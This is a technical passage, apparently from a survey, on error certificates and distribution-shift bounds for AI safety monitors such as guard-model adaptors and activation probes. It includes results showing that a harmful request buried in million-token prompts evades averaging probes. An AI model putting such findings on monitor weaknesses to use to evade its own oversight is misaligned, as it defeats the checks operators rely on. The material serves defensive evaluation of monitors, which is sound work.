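On BeaverTails, the LoRA-GT monitors had useful certificates, but their test error was 2.1 to 6.7 points higher than that of the LoRA monitors, which had no useful certificates. The certificates assume that the frozen guard model did not depend on S. Lamb and colleagues are not aware that any of the four datasets was in the guard models' training data, but they did not train those models. If a guard model had been trained on S, an 80-bit description of the adaptor would leave out most of the monitor's information about S.

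### How the penalty relates to training information

PAC-Bayes bounds also cover random training procedures. The penalty is then the KL divergence from the distribution of W given S, written P_{W|S}, to the prior Π. Averaged over samples, it splits into two terms:

E[D(P_{W|S}‖Π)] = I(S;W) + D(P_W‖Π),

where P_W is the distribution of W over all samples and runs. To get this, write the log-ratio of P_{W|S} to Π as the log-ratio of P_{W|S} to P_W plus that of P_W to Π, and take the average.

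The last term cannot be negative, so the average penalty is at least I(S;W). The two are equal if the prior is P_W, which Banerjee and Montúfar call the oracle prior. A developer can't compute P_W because it depends on the unknown distribution P. With another prior, the average penalty is larger, but the developer can calculate the penalty for their particular monitor.

### The 80-bit adaptor under each bound

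There are at most 2⁸⁰ possible 80-bit adaptors. With the guard model and the random seed fixed, the entropy of W is therefore at most 80 ln 2 ≈ 55.5 nats, and so is I(S;W). By Theorem 1, the expected gap is at most √(55.5/1,584), or 18.7 points, for Egida's 792 examples and at most 3.1 points for Aegis's 28,984. The 2-bit rounding uses only three of its four possible values, which lowers the limit on I(S;W) to 46.2 nats and the limit on the Egida gap to 17.1 points.

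The simple PAC-Bayes formula gives nearly the same numbers for a single monitor. Its penalty totals 63.1 nats, including 11 extra bits that record the length of the description. At 95% confidence, the monitor's error on fresh data is at most 20.4 points above its training error on Egida, and at most 3.4 points above it on Aegis.

Theorem 3 is much worse, requiring (2/0.1²)(55.45/0.05 + ln 40), or about 222,500 examples, to keep 95% of runs within 10 points. The version by Bassily and colleagues requires about 81,000, and the PAC-Bayes formula about 3,300. The first two theorems use only the average information, so they must also cover procedures that generalize well in most runs but memorize the data in a few. The PAC-Bayes formula requires fewer examples because it uses the fact that the 80-bit limit applies to every run.

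An untouched test set would need about 150 examples for the same 10 points.

### Is it better to hold out data?

Lamb and colleagues compared their certificates with held-out bounds by reserving between 0.1% and 50% of the training data for validation. When the reserved share was very small, their certificates were tighter by up to 27 points on Egida and 24 on OpenAI Moderation. The held-out bounds became tighter on these two datasets at a share of around 10%, or only about 80 and 130 examples. On Aegis this happened at around 1%, or 290 examples. On BeaverTails the two methods stayed within 3 points of each other.

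The Egida dataset also has 196 test examples that training did not use. The 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard with LoRA-GT misclassified 28 of them, a test error of 14.3%. The binomial upper limit on its error is 19.1%, half of its PAC-Bayes certificate of 38.2%.

For standard LoRA, this method also gives a much lower error limit than the PAC-Bayes certificate of 100%. On BeaverTails, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard with LoRA had a test error of 14.1% on 33,396 examples. Lamb and colleagues picked this version from six because it had the lowest test error, so a fair limit requires dividing the 5% failure probability by six. With that correction, the limit is still only about 14.6%.

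Lamb and colleagues argue that held-out bounds do not explain why a monitor generalizes, since two adaptors with the same held-out error get the same limit even if one is a thousand times longer. That is a good reason to study PAC-Bayes bounds. But an operator who wants the lowest valid limit on error should usually set aside a few hundred labelled prompts for a held-out bound, unless labels are so scarce that they are all needed for training.

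Bazinet and colleagues certify a large model without shortening its description. They train a simpler surrogate that has a good certificate, then count how often the two models disagree on unlabelled data. The large model's error is at most the surrogate's error plus the rate of disagreement. For an image classifier with a test error of 5.8% on CIFAR-10, the best surrogate gave an upper limit of 17.4% on the classifier's error. That surrogate's own certificate came from a test-set bound, and the methods based on training-set bounds gave limits between 28% and 82%. The approach reduces the need for labelled data, but the unlabelled data must come from P, so it still assumes that deployment matches training.

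### What counts as the same distribution

The certificates of Lamb and colleagues apply to one combination of prompt distribution, response-generating model, system prompt and sampling settings. A change to any of these is a distribution shift, which the certificates do not cover. Recertifying a fixed adaptor requires a labelled sample from the new distribution and one pass over that sample.

The bound can cover hostile inputs. Egida, for example, consists of jailbreak attempts, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. A certificate for Egida covers future attempts drawn from the same distribution, but not those from attackers who change their methods.

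Deployment can fail to match training even without attackers. Egida's responses come from ten language models, and the certificate applies to the mixture. If the ten contributed equally, the monitor could mislabel every response from one of them and still have an overall error of 14.3%. The certificate would be valid for the mixture, but it would not cover an operator who deployed only that model.

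### How a low error can hide missed harm

All these certificates bound the overall error. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, a monitor that lets every prompt through has an error of 0.1%, far below every figure in the table.

The miss rate is at most the overall error divided by the share of prompts that are harmful. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, certifying a miss rate below 10% this way requires an overall error below 0.01%. A monitor with HaloGuard's false-alarm rate of 4.3% would not meet that requirement even if it caught every harmful prompt.

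The information bounds have the same problem, because only the harmful training examples count towards a bound on the miss rate. If one in 1,000 of 28,984 training examples were harmful, only about 29 would count. For the 80-bit adaptor, Theorem 1 would then limit the expected gap in the miss rate to 98 percentage points instead of 3.1.

Certifying the miss rate requires an untouched test set of harmful prompts, drawn independently from the harmful part of P. The binomial calculation then works as before. If the monitor catches all of 59 harmful prompts, its miss rate is below 5% with 95% confidence. If it misses 30 out of 300, the upper limit is 13.3%. The false-alarm rate requires a separate sample of harmless prompts. Computing each limit at 97.5% confidence ensures that both hold together with at least 95% confidence.

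Harmful prompts are hard to find. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, a developer would have to label about 300,000 randomly sampled prompts to get 300 harmful ones. Labelling only the prompts that the monitor flags would take less work, but it would leave out every harmful prompt that the monitor missed. The developer could also write harmful prompts or take them from a benchmark, but the certificate would then apply to the distribution of those prompts. To extend it to real traffic, the developer would have to assume that the harmful prompts there are similar.

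## What happens to the bound when the inputs shift?

After deployment, an operator cares about E[L(W,Q) − L(W,S)], the expected error on inputs from Q minus the training error. Theorem 1 does not limit this gap, because line 1 of its proof fails. For a fixed monitor w, the gap g(s,w) = L(w,Q) − L(w,s) no longer averages zero. Its average is now

E[g(S̄,w)] = L(w,Q) − L(w,P).

When the monitor's inputs move from P to Q, its error can change by anything from −100 to +100 percentage points. Line 2 still holds, because the training error varies around its average as much as before. Lemma 1 also holds, but it now limits the distance between the gap and this unknown change, rather than between the gap and zero.

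### Drawing the imaginary sample from Q

To repair the proof, we let the sample in the imaginary, independent pair be S̃, which consists of n independent examples drawn from Q instead of P. Then L(w,Q) − L(w,S̃) again averages zero for every w. If the loss is subgaussian with parameter σ under Q, this difference is subgaussian with parameter σ/√n, by the same argument as in line 2.

The cost is that the real pair now differs from the imaginary one in two respects: W depends on S, and S comes from P. The KL divergence between the pairs counts both. Write p(s,w) for the joint distribution of the real pair, p(w) for the distribution of W alone, and Pⁿ and Qⁿ for the distributions of n independent examples. Then

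ln [p(s,w) / (p(w) Qⁿ(s))] = ln [p(s,w) / (p(w) Pⁿ(s))] + ln [Pⁿ(s) / Qⁿ(s)].

Averaged over the real pair, the right-hand side is I(S;W) + n D(P‖Q). The factor n appears because the log-ratio of Pⁿ to Qⁿ adds up over n independent examples. With Δ for the expected gap, the Donsker–Varadhan formula gives, as in Lemma 1,

I(S;W) + n D(P‖Q) ≥ λΔ − λ²σ²/(2n) for every λ.

The right-hand side is largest at λ = nΔ/σ², where it equals nΔ²/(2σ²). Rearranging gives the shifted bound:

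|E[L(W,Q) − L(W,S)]| ≤ √(2σ²(I(S;W)/n + D(P‖Q))).

If Q equals P, this is Theorem 1 again.

In *Information-theoretic analysis for transfer learning*, Wu, Manton and colleagues (2020) proved the shifted bound by treating each training example separately, as Bu and colleagues had done without a shift. Their main version replaces I(S;W)/n with the information W holds about a single example, and the formula above is a slightly looser consequence. In *Learning under Distribution Mismatch and Model Misspecification*, Masiha, Gohari and colleagues (2022) reached the same formula through rate–distortion theory, which studies the least error possible when a message is compressed to a given number of bits. They showed that the formula is an upper limit on the largest gap that any training procedure could produce with a given amount of training information.

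Wu and colleagues write μ for the training distribution and μ′ for the deployment distribution, and Masiha and colleagues do the reverse. So D(μ‖μ′) in the Wu paper and D(μ′‖μ) in the Masiha paper are both D(P‖Q).

The shifted bound also changes the condition on the loss, which must be subgaussian under Q rather than under P as in Theorem 1. This makes no difference for the 0–1 loss, since σ is 1/2 either way. But cross-entropy is unbounded, so a developer using it would have to assume something about losses on inputs that nobody has seen yet.

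### Why more training data stop helping

The bound divides the training information by n but not D(P‖Q), because each of the n training examples comes from the wrong distribution and their total contribution grows in proportion to n. For the 80-bit adaptor from the previous section, the table gives the largest expected gap that the bound allows, in percentage points.

| D(P‖Q) in nats | 792 examples | 28,984 examples | Unlimited examples |
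|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.7 | 3.1 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 21.2 | 10.5 | 10.0 |
| 0.5 | 53.4 | 50.1 | 50.0 |
| 2 | vacuous | vacuous | vacuous |

Suppose that half of the training prompts are of one kind and that only the share of this kind changes. If it rises to 60%, D(P‖Q) is about 0.02. At 90% it is about 0.5, and at 99.5% it is about 2.

The bound can be nearly exact for small shifts. If a monitor mislabels every prompt of one kind and no others, its error rate rises by 10 points when that kind's share of prompts goes from 50% to 60%, and the bound allows 10.1 points for the shift. When the share reaches 90%, the error rate has risen by 40 points and the bound allows about 50.

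A monitor like that is wrong half the time in training, though. Good monitors are better protected than the formula suggests. Sorting examples into those that a monitor labels correctly and those it gets wrong cannot increase the KL divergence between P and Q. If the monitor's error is 5% on P and D(P‖Q) is 0.02, its error e on Q must therefore satisfy

0.05 ln(0.05/e) + 0.95 ln(0.95/(1 − e)) ≤ 0.02,

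which limits e to 10.6%. The increase is at most 5.6 points instead of 10.

Wu and colleagues calculate the exact expected gap for Bu and colleagues' example of estimating a normal variable's mean, but with a different mean at deployment. If the variance is 1, the gap is 2/n + 2D(P‖Q). More data cannot remove the second term, so the bound's failure to approach zero is not just a weakness of the proof, although the bound overstates the gap that remains. With D(P‖Q) = 0.02, the gap approaches 0.04 as n grows, while the bound in the longer version of the paper, Wu, Manton and colleagues (2022), *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Transfer Learning*, approaches about 0.29.

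Masiha and colleagues argue that the benefit of collecting more training data fades once I(S;W)/n falls to about the size of D(P‖Q). For the 80-bit adaptor and a shift of 0.02 nats, this happens at about 2,800 examples, where the bound is 14.1 points. Ten times as many examples lower the bound to 10.5, and no amount of data lowers it below 10. With a shift of 0.5 nats, the benefit fades at about 110 examples.

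They also conclude that a limited amount of overfitting does little harm if deployment differs from training anyway. The LoRA-GT adaptor with a separate scaling factor for each layer takes 576 bits instead of 80. On 28,984 examples, the extra length raises the gap the bound allows from 3.1 to 8.3 points without a shift, and from 10.5 to 13.0 points with a shift of 0.02 nats. But this smaller increase is only in the bound, and a longer adaptor could still overfit as much as it would have without the shift.

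Only extra examples from P lose their value in this way. Wu and colleagues also cover training on examples from both P and Q, with a weight α on the average loss over those from Q. The bound then multiplies the term that contains D(P‖Q) by 1 − α. They suggest moving α towards 1 as the number of examples from Q grows.

### A floor under the gap

An upper bound cannot show that a shift does any harm. For this Masiha and colleagues prove a lower bound on the expected gap. For the 0–1 loss, and with I for I(S;W), it is

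E[L(W,Q) − L(W,P)] − (1/√n)·[√(I/8) + (exp(I) − 1)/√(8I)].

The expectation at the start is the average harm done by the shift itself. The rest is a correction for overfitting that disappears as n grows. With 28,984 examples and 1 nat of training information, the correction is 0.6 points. But it contains the exponential of I, which is about 10²⁴ for the 80-bit adaptor's 55.5 nats. The lower bound is then roughly −3 × 10²⁰, which is vacuous because the quantity it bounds can never be below −1.

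Theorem 1 gives a far better floor here. The gap is the sum of two parts:

L(W,Q) − L(W,S) = [L(W,Q) − L(W,P)] + [L(W,P) − L(W,S)].

The expression in the last brackets is the original generalization gap, and Theorem 1 bounds its average within ±3.1 points for the 80-bit adaptor. If the shift raises the average error by 10 points, the expected gap after the shift is at least 6.9 points. With more examples from P, this lower bound rises towards 10 points. More data could help by producing a different monitor that does better on the new inputs, but these bounds don't guarantee that.

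### Changed prompts and changed labels

The divergence in the bound compares distributions over pairs of a prompt and its label. It splits into a part for the prompts and a part for the labels:

D(P‖Q) = D(P_X‖Q_X) + E[D(P_{Y|X}‖Q_{Y|X})].

Here P_X and Q_X are the distributions of prompts alone, P_{Y|X} and Q_{Y|X} are the distributions of the label given the prompt, and the expectation is over prompts from P. Wu and colleagues use this split to compute the divergence in an experiment with logistic regression on two-dimensional points, where both the points and the labelling rule change. In that experiment, their bound was tighter than one based on Rademacher complexity, an older measure of how well a family of models can fit random labels.

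Under covariate shift, the label part of D(P‖Q) is zero, so D(P‖Q) equals the divergence between the distributions of prompts. In principle, unlabelled traffic is then enough to determine it.

The divergence can be infinite under concept shift. Wu and colleagues remark that it is infinite whenever the label is a deterministic function of the input. If they were right, the shifted bound would be useless for any monitor whose harm policy gives every prompt exactly one correct label, even if the policy never changed.

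The remark is too broad, because deterministic labels make the divergence infinite only when the labelling rules differ on prompts that P produces. If the same policy applies in training and in deployment, each prompt has the same label under P and Q. The label part of the divergence is then zero, and the total is finite whenever D(P_X‖Q_X) is. If the policy changes and reverses the label of a single prompt that sometimes occurs in training, the divergence is infinite, because P gives positive probability to that prompt with its old label and Q gives this combination none. Wu and colleagues add the exception for matching labels in the longer version.

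A policy change that affects one prompt in a million can make the divergence infinite, even though it can alter the error by at most one ten-thousandth of a percentage point. Disagreement among annotators makes the divergence finite, but still out of proportion to the possible change in error. If a new rule affects 1% of prompts, and the share of annotators who call them harmful falls from 95% to 5%, the divergence is 2.65 nats for each affected prompt and 0.0265 nats overall. For the 80-bit adaptor with 28,984 examples, the gap allowed by the bound then rises from 3.1 to 11.9 points, although the change in labels can alter the error by at most 0.9 points.

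### When a tenth of the traffic is new

Suppose 10% of the prompts in deployment are of a kind that never occurred in training, such as requests in a new language, and the other 90% follow P exactly. For any prompt that P can produce, the ratio of P to Q is 1/0.9, so D(P‖Q) = ln(1/0.9) = 0.105 nats. This shift adds 23 points to the bound.

D(Q‖P) is infinite because it averages over deployment prompts, and Q gives positive probability to some prompts that P never produces. For those prompts, the ratio of Q to P is infinite. D(P‖Q) averages over training prompts, so the new prompts affect it only by making each training prompt slightly less likely under Q.

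The divergence that ignores the new prompts gives the useful bound because those prompts make up only 10% of the traffic. Even if the monitor mislabels all of them, its error rises by no more than 10 points. The bound depends only on the share of traffic that is new, which can be worked out from the familiar prompts.

For the same reason, the correct labels of the new prompts do not affect D(P‖Q). The bound allows a gap of 23 points whether those labels follow the old policy or its exact opposite.

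The roles are reversed if deployment lacks something that training had. Developers often train on synthetic prompts, some of which may follow templates that no real user would type. If such prompts make up a tenth of the training data and the rest matches deployment, D(P‖Q) is infinite and D(Q‖P) is 0.105. The shifted bound is then vacuous, although the only change is the absence of prompts that the monitor would never need to handle in deployment.

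Wang and Mao (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, show that when the loss has a fixed range, the bound can use the KL divergence between P and Q in either direction, so one may choose the smaller. For a fixed monitor w and the 0–1 loss, applying the Donsker–Varadhan formula with P as the reference distribution instead of Q limits the difference between L(w,Q) and L(w,P) to √(D(Q‖P)/2). Adding the original bound on the gap between L(W,P) and L(W,S) then gives a bound on the gap between L(W,Q) and L(W,S). In the example of the unused templates, this bound is 3.1 + 23.0 = 26.1 points for the 80-bit adaptor. If the loss has no fixed range, the direction matters because the condition on the loss's tails must hold under the reference distribution.

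### Adding total variation to the original bound

In the example of the new traffic the shift can add at most 10 points, and a KL divergence allows 23. Total variation gives the exact figure. For the 0–1 loss, L(w,P) is the probability of an event under P, namely that monitor w mislabels the example. L(w,Q) is the probability of the same event under Q. The two probabilities can differ by at most the total variation, so

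|L(w,Q) − L(w,P)| ≤ TV(P,Q).

Adding this to Theorem 1 gives

|E[L(W,Q) − L(W,S)]| ≤ √(I(S;W)/(2n)) + TV(P,Q).

Wang and Mao give both the split into two gaps and the inequality for total variation. The next table compares this version with the shifted bound for the 80-bit adaptor and 28,984 examples. In the language examples, only the share of English changes, and prompts within each language stay the same. The last two columns are in percentage points.

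| Change after training | D(P‖Q) | D(Q‖P) | Total variation | Gap allowed using D(P‖Q) | Gap allowed using total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English falls from 90% to 87% | 0.0043 | 0.0046 | 0.03 | 5.6 | 6.1 |
| English falls from 90% to 50% | 0.368 | 0.511 | 0.40 | 43.0 | 43.1 |
| A tenth of deployment prompts are new | 0.105 | infinite | 0.10 | 23.2 | 13.1 |
| A tenth of training prompts never recur | infinite | 0.105 | 0.10 | vacuous | 13.1 |
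| Both of these | infinite | infinite | 0.10 | vacuous | 13.1 |

Total variation gives a much tighter bound when new prompts appear or old ones vanish, and a slightly looser one for the changes in language. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation alone never exceeds √(D(P‖Q)/2). But the shifted bound adds the training information and the divergence under one square root, which gives a smaller total than adding two separate roots.

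The inequality for total variation holds for each monitor separately, so it also extends the single-run certificates from the previous section. If a monitor makes 50 mistakes on 1,000 test prompts from P, the upper limit on its error is 6.3%. If the total variation between P and Q is at most 0.10, its error on Q is at most 16.3% with the same confidence. The same shift raises the lowest certificate on Aegis from 17.8% to 27.8%.

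Masiha and colleagues' own single-run theorem replaces the KL divergences with Rényi divergences of order 2, which give more weight to large ratios. In the new-traffic example, it limits the gap to about 23 points with 95% confidence, compared with 13.4 points for the PAC-Bayes formula plus total variation.

All of this concerns the monitor's overall error. Suppose only a tenth of the traffic in deployment is of the new kind, but half of the harmful prompts are. The distribution of harmful prompts has then shifted by a total variation distance of at least 0.5, and the monitor's miss rate could rise by 50 points while its overall error rises by less than 10 points.

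### Bounds that use other distances

Later work replaces the KL divergence with other measures of distance, usually to avoid infinite values or to weaken the assumptions about the loss. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) derives most of these bounds from one theorem. The proof moves from the imaginary pair to the real pair in two stages, through any intermediate distribution. It measures one stage with an f-divergence, a family that includes the KL divergence, and the other with an integral probability metric, which is the largest gap between a function's averages under two distributions, taken over a chosen class of functions. Using only the f-divergence stage gives bounds like the shifted bound above, while using only the other stage gives bounds based on total variation or on the Wasserstein distance, which is the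 average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

In this framework, a bound based on the χ²-divergence assumes less about the loss, requiring only a limit on its variance under Q and no condition on its tails. For a monitor's 0–1 loss, though, no bound in the family is tighter than total variation computed directly between the real and imaginary pairs. Liu and colleagues show that this quantity never exceeds the corresponding bound from any of the usual f-divergences. It is hard to compute in practice because it involves the joint distribution of the parameters and a training example.

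Their formulas for the change in error from P to Q can be applied to the case where a tenth of the traffic is new. The squared Hellinger distance, another f-divergence, gives a bound of 32 points. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences from P and from Q to an equal mixture of the two, gives 27. Both bounds are looser than the 23 points from D(P‖Q), and all three are far above the true maximum of 10.

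Unlike the KL divergence, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is always finite, because the mixture has positive probability wherever P or Q does. If a tenth of the training prompts never recur and a tenth of the deployment prompts are new, both KL divergences are infinite, but the Jensen–Shannon bound is 37 points. *Learning Algorithm Generalization Error Bounds via Auxiliary Distributions* (Aminian, Masiha and colleagues, 2022) applies the same idea to the training information. It compares the real and imaginary pairs with a third distribution between them, which gives bounds that stay finite even when I(S;W) is infinite.

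None of these measures depends on how similar two prompts are. If every deployment prompt contained a typing error that never occurred in training, P and Q would have no prompts in common, so total variation would be 1 and D(P‖Q) would be infinite. The Wasserstein distance could still be small, because each prompt has a close neighbour in the training distribution. Wu and colleagues derive a bound that uses this distance, but it requires a Lipschitz loss, meaning that the loss changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between two examples. The 0–1 loss changes by 1 when a verdict flips. If a tiny edit can flip it, the multiple must be very large, which makes the bound very large too.

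Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, extend this approach to distributions whose supports do not match, meaning that one produces inputs the other never does. They point out that the usual definition of concept shift fails in this case. It compares the label probabilities for the same input in training and deployment, but the training distribution P does not determine label probabilities for inputs that never occur in training. A written harm policy may still determine the correct label for such a prompt.

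They solve this by comparing neighbours instead of identical inputs. A version of optimal transport matches each deployment input mainly with nearby training inputs. The average distance between matched inputs, plus a small adjustment that makes the matching unique, is their covariate shift. The average difference between the label distributions of matched inputs is their concept shift. For a fixed model, the error on Q is then at most

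error on P + a × (covariate shift) + b × (concept shift),

where a and b depend on how quickly the model's output and the loss can change. The bound applies to regression as well as classification, and to labels that vary between annotators.

Chen and Xia tested the bound on three real tasks. When the task was to predict the stability of enzymes from 120 families that were not in the training data, most estimated bounds lay just above the measured errors. The bounds also followed the error closely on handwritten digits whose colours had changed. On PACS, a set of object images in several artistic styles, the bound rose and fell with the error but was much looser.

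Two requirements limit the bound's use for safety classifiers. It needs the multiples a and b, which are hard to calculate for a large language model. In their image experiments, Chen and Xia avoid this difficulty by treating the network's internal representation as the input, so that only the last linear layer counts as the model. The bound also needs an estimate of the concept shift, which they make from labelled examples of both distributions. An operator who has labelled deployment prompts can already count the monitor's mistakes on them and compute a binomial limit without a measure of distance. In that case, the bound helps diagnose how much of the error may come from new inputs and how much from new labels.

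## How far do safety classifiers' inputs shift in practice, and can the shift be measured?

To use the bounds in the previous section, an operator needs a value for the distance between the training and deployment distributions, either D(P‖Q) or total variation. Studies of safety classifiers usually measure instead how many more mistakes a monitor makes on a new kind of input. An experiment at Google DeepMind shows that a large distance doesn't always mean many more mistakes.

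### Long prompts and long conversations

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the hidden vectors of the language model it monitors. The language model computes these vectors anyway, so a probe adds very little computation. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their training data contained short prompts and multi-turn conversations but no long prompts, because including those made training take 22 times as much computation. To test the probes, they built prompts close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens by placing a harmful request before, after or in the middle of a large body of code.

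The table shows five of the probes. The first three columns of figures are miss rates, and the last is the false-alarm rate on long harmless prompts.

| Probe | Short attacks | Long attacks | Multi-turn attacks | False alarms, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% |
| Selected probe, best ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% |
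| Linear, highest running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 13.6% |
| Attention, with long prompts in training | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 1.2% |

The simplest probe scores every token and takes the average. A harmful request of 100 tokens among a million hardly changes that average, so the probe missed 99% of the long attacks. The attention probe learns how much weight to give each token, but it still averages over the whole prompt and missed 88%. The probe the team selected for further experiments averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest average, so one suspicious passage is enough to trigger it, however long the prompt is. This probe missed only 3%.

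Long attacks are easier to catch if false alarms don't matter. The linear probe that uses its highest running average missed 1.7% of them, but it flagged 13.6% of the long harmless prompts and 75% of the harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

The selected probe missed a quarter of the multi-turn attacks even though the training data included such attacks, so unfamiliarity can't fully explain the misses. The team set each probe's threshold on data without multi-turn attacks, which may have contributed. They also made every test set differ from the training data in some way, so even the figures for short attacks don't cleanly measure error on P.

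A request for an attack is just as harmful inside a million tokens of code, so the move from short to long prompts is a covariate shift. Short prompts and million-token prompts do not overlap, so the total variation between their distributions is 1, the maximum, and both KL divergences are infinite. These values depend only on the prompts, so they are the same for all five probes in the table. The bounds are therefore vacuous for every probe, although one misses 1.3% of the long attacks and another misses 99.1%.

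In practice, long prompts would make up only part of the traffic. If a tenth of the harmful prompts were long and the rest were short, the total variation distance for harmful prompts would be 0.10, so the miss rate could rise by at most 10 points. The simplest probe's miss rate would rise from 13.7% to 22.2%, close to that limit, while the selected probe's would fall from 8.6% to 8.0%. The distance therefore limits how much a shift can raise any monitor's miss rate, but doesn't predict how a particular monitor's will change.

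### Moving a probe to another dataset

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, trained probes on one safety dataset and tested them on another. The datasets were BeaverTails, which consists of curated prompts, and Toxic-chat, which comes from real conversations with users. Six language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters answered 1,000 prompts from each dataset. Llama Guard 3 labelled every answer as safe or unsafe, so the labelling rule was the same for both datasets. However, this means that a probe's score measures its agreement with Llama Guard, including Llama Guard's mistakes.

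The results are in AUROC, the probability that a monitor gives a random harmful example a higher score than a random harmless one. Random scoring gives 50%. On new examples from their own dataset, the probes scored 96.5% for BeaverTails and 88.6% for Toxic-chat. When the dataset changed but the language model stayed the same, they averaged 78.3%, about 14 points below their same-dataset average.

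AUROC does not depend on a threshold. If a shift lowered every score by the same amount, AUROC would stay the same, but a monitor with a fixed threshold would miss more of the harmful prompts. The 14-point fall therefore does not give an error rate in deployment, and the bounds on 0–1 error do not apply to it directly.

Bakker and Louizos also trained probes on the angles between an example's activations and those of 600 training examples, called anchors, instead of on the activations themselves. This let them apply a probe to a language model it was not trained on, but it did not help with new data, and the average across datasets was 77.9%. When both the model and the dataset changed, the probes scored 79.6% going from Toxic-chat to BeaverTails and 65.1% in the other direction. Toxic-chat examples tended to lie farther from the BeaverTails anchors, which may explain the 65.1%. Unlike the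 KL divergence, this distance reflects how similar two examples are, but the evidence linking it to the probes' scores comes from a single pair of datasets.

### When the text stays the same and its representation changes

A probe can also fail when the prompts have not changed. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated an update to the language model underneath a toxicity classifier. They used a Qwen model to turn 10,000 comments from news sites into unit-length embeddings and trained a logistic regression on them. They then froze the classifier, added noise to the test embeddings and rescaled them to unit length.

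Small amounts of noise barely affected the classifier, but its AUROC fell from between 85% and 90% to about 50% once the noise parameter σ passed 0.02. Its average confidence fell much less, from 0.85 to 0.73, and it made 72% of its mistakes with a confidence above 0.8. An operator who watched only the average confidence might notice a change, but would not guess that the classifier was now no better than chance.

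The paper describes the threshold for this collapse as a drift of 1% to 2%, but this probably understates the change. In the formula for the main type of noise, as written, σ is the standard deviation in each coordinate. With 896 coordinates and σ = 0.02, the noise has a length of 0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.6, or 60% of the embedding's length. That turns the embedding by about 31 degrees, while the paper gives about one degree.

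The explanation for the collapse is also incomplete. Sahoo and colleagues estimate that at σ = 0.02 the noise in the classifier's score is about as strong as the signal. If the scores were roughly normal, independent noise of that strength would lower an AUROC of 85% only to about 75%, so something else must account for the rest of the fall. Sahoo and colleagues also warn that real updates may change embeddings differently. Bakker and Louizos tested real models by moving ordinary probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, whose activations have the same dimensions, and the probes performed no better than chance. However, switching models is a much larger change than a routine update.

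The update changes the map from a comment X to its representation T. The comments and their correct labels stay the same, so P equals Q, D(P‖Q) is zero, and there is no covariate shift in the text. Because the map is part of the monitor, the update produces a new monitor, and the old one's measured error does not apply to it. If we instead treat the embedding as the classifier's input, the input distribution does change, but the probability of each label given the embedding generally changes too, so this is generally not pure covariate shift either.

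This failure takes less work to check than a change in traffic because it needs no new labels. The old labelled test set still comes from the right distribution, so the developer can run the updated monitor on it and count the mistakes again. The binomial limit from the new count is valid if nobody used the test set to choose the update.

### Why no sample can cap the divergence

A certificate for shifted inputs needs an upper limit on D(P‖Q), because if the operator puts too small a value into the bound, the resulting limit on the error may be false. Without further assumptions, the operator can't get this upper limit from samples of training and deployment prompts.

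Suppose one training prompt in 100,000 follows an odd template. If deployment matches training exactly, D(P‖Q) is zero. If the template never occurs in deployment and nothing else changes, D(P‖Q) is infinite. Even in the first case, an operator who collects 10,000 deployment prompts has a 90% chance of never seeing the template, and such a sample looks like one from the second case.

A method with 95% confidence must return "infinite" at least 95% of the time in the second scenario, since no finite limit would be correct. Because the samples differ so rarely, it must also return "infinite" at least 85% of the time in the first scenario, where nothing has shifted. With a rarer template, this minimum approaches 95%, so a method that is valid for every pair of distributions almost always fails to give a useful limit.

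Estimates without a confidence level have the same problem. *Estimation of KL Divergence* (Bu, Zou and colleagues, 2016) proved that every estimator of D(P‖Q) has an infinite worst-case squared error, whatever the sample size. *Minimax Rate-Optimal Estimation of Divergences between Discrete Distributions* (Han, Jiao and Weissman, 2016) proved this independently. The error is infinite even if there are only two kinds of prompt. Suppose each kind makes up half of the training data, and the first kind's share in deployment is one in two million. D(P‖Q) is then about 6.6 nats. If the share were e^(−1,000,000) instead, D(P‖Q) would be about 500,000 nats. In either case, 10,000 deployment prompts will almost certainly contain none of the first kind.

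Removing the odd template changes total variation by only 0.00001. But total variation is no easier to bound from above when there are very many possible prompts. Suppose there are a trillion equally likely prompts. If training and deployment both draw from all of them, total variation is 0. If the prompts are split at random into two halves, one for training and one for deployment, it is 1. In either case, if an operator samples 10,000 prompts from training and 10,000 from deployment, the chance that any prompt appears twice is about one in 5,000. Without repeats, the operator can't tell from the samples which case is true. Real prompts have structure that arbitrary symbols lack, but to use it an operator has to assume something about which prompts belong together.

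### What McAllester and Stratos proved

The best-known result on this subject concerns estimates in the other direction, which give a lower limit on mutual information. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) considers methods that compute this limit from N samples and are right at least 99% of the time, whatever the distribution. It proves that, for N of at least 50, such a method will report at most 2 ln N + 5 nats with probability at least 96%. For 10,000 samples this ceiling is 23.4 nats, even if the true value is in the thousands.

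Their corresponding ceiling for a KL divergence is ln N, or 9.2 nats for 10,000 samples. It applies even if the method knows P completely and only has to learn about Q from samples. To prove it, they mix a little of P into Q:

Q̃ = (1 − 1/N)·Q + (1/N)·P.

Q̃ gives every event at least 1/N of its probability under P, so D(P‖Q̃) is at most ln N. But with probability at least one in four, all N samples from Q̃ come from its Q component and look just like samples from Q. A method that often reported more than ln N for Q would therefore also do so too often for Q̃, where the report would be wrong. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) states the same limit for methods that have only samples from both distributions.

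So these theorems cap how large a guaranteed lower limit can be, but only the odd-template example rules out upper limits. The cap hardly matters for the shift term, because the bound on the 0–1 error is already vacuous at 2 nats. A sample of 10,000 prompts could in principle prove that the divergence exceeds 2 nats, and so that the shifted bound is useless.

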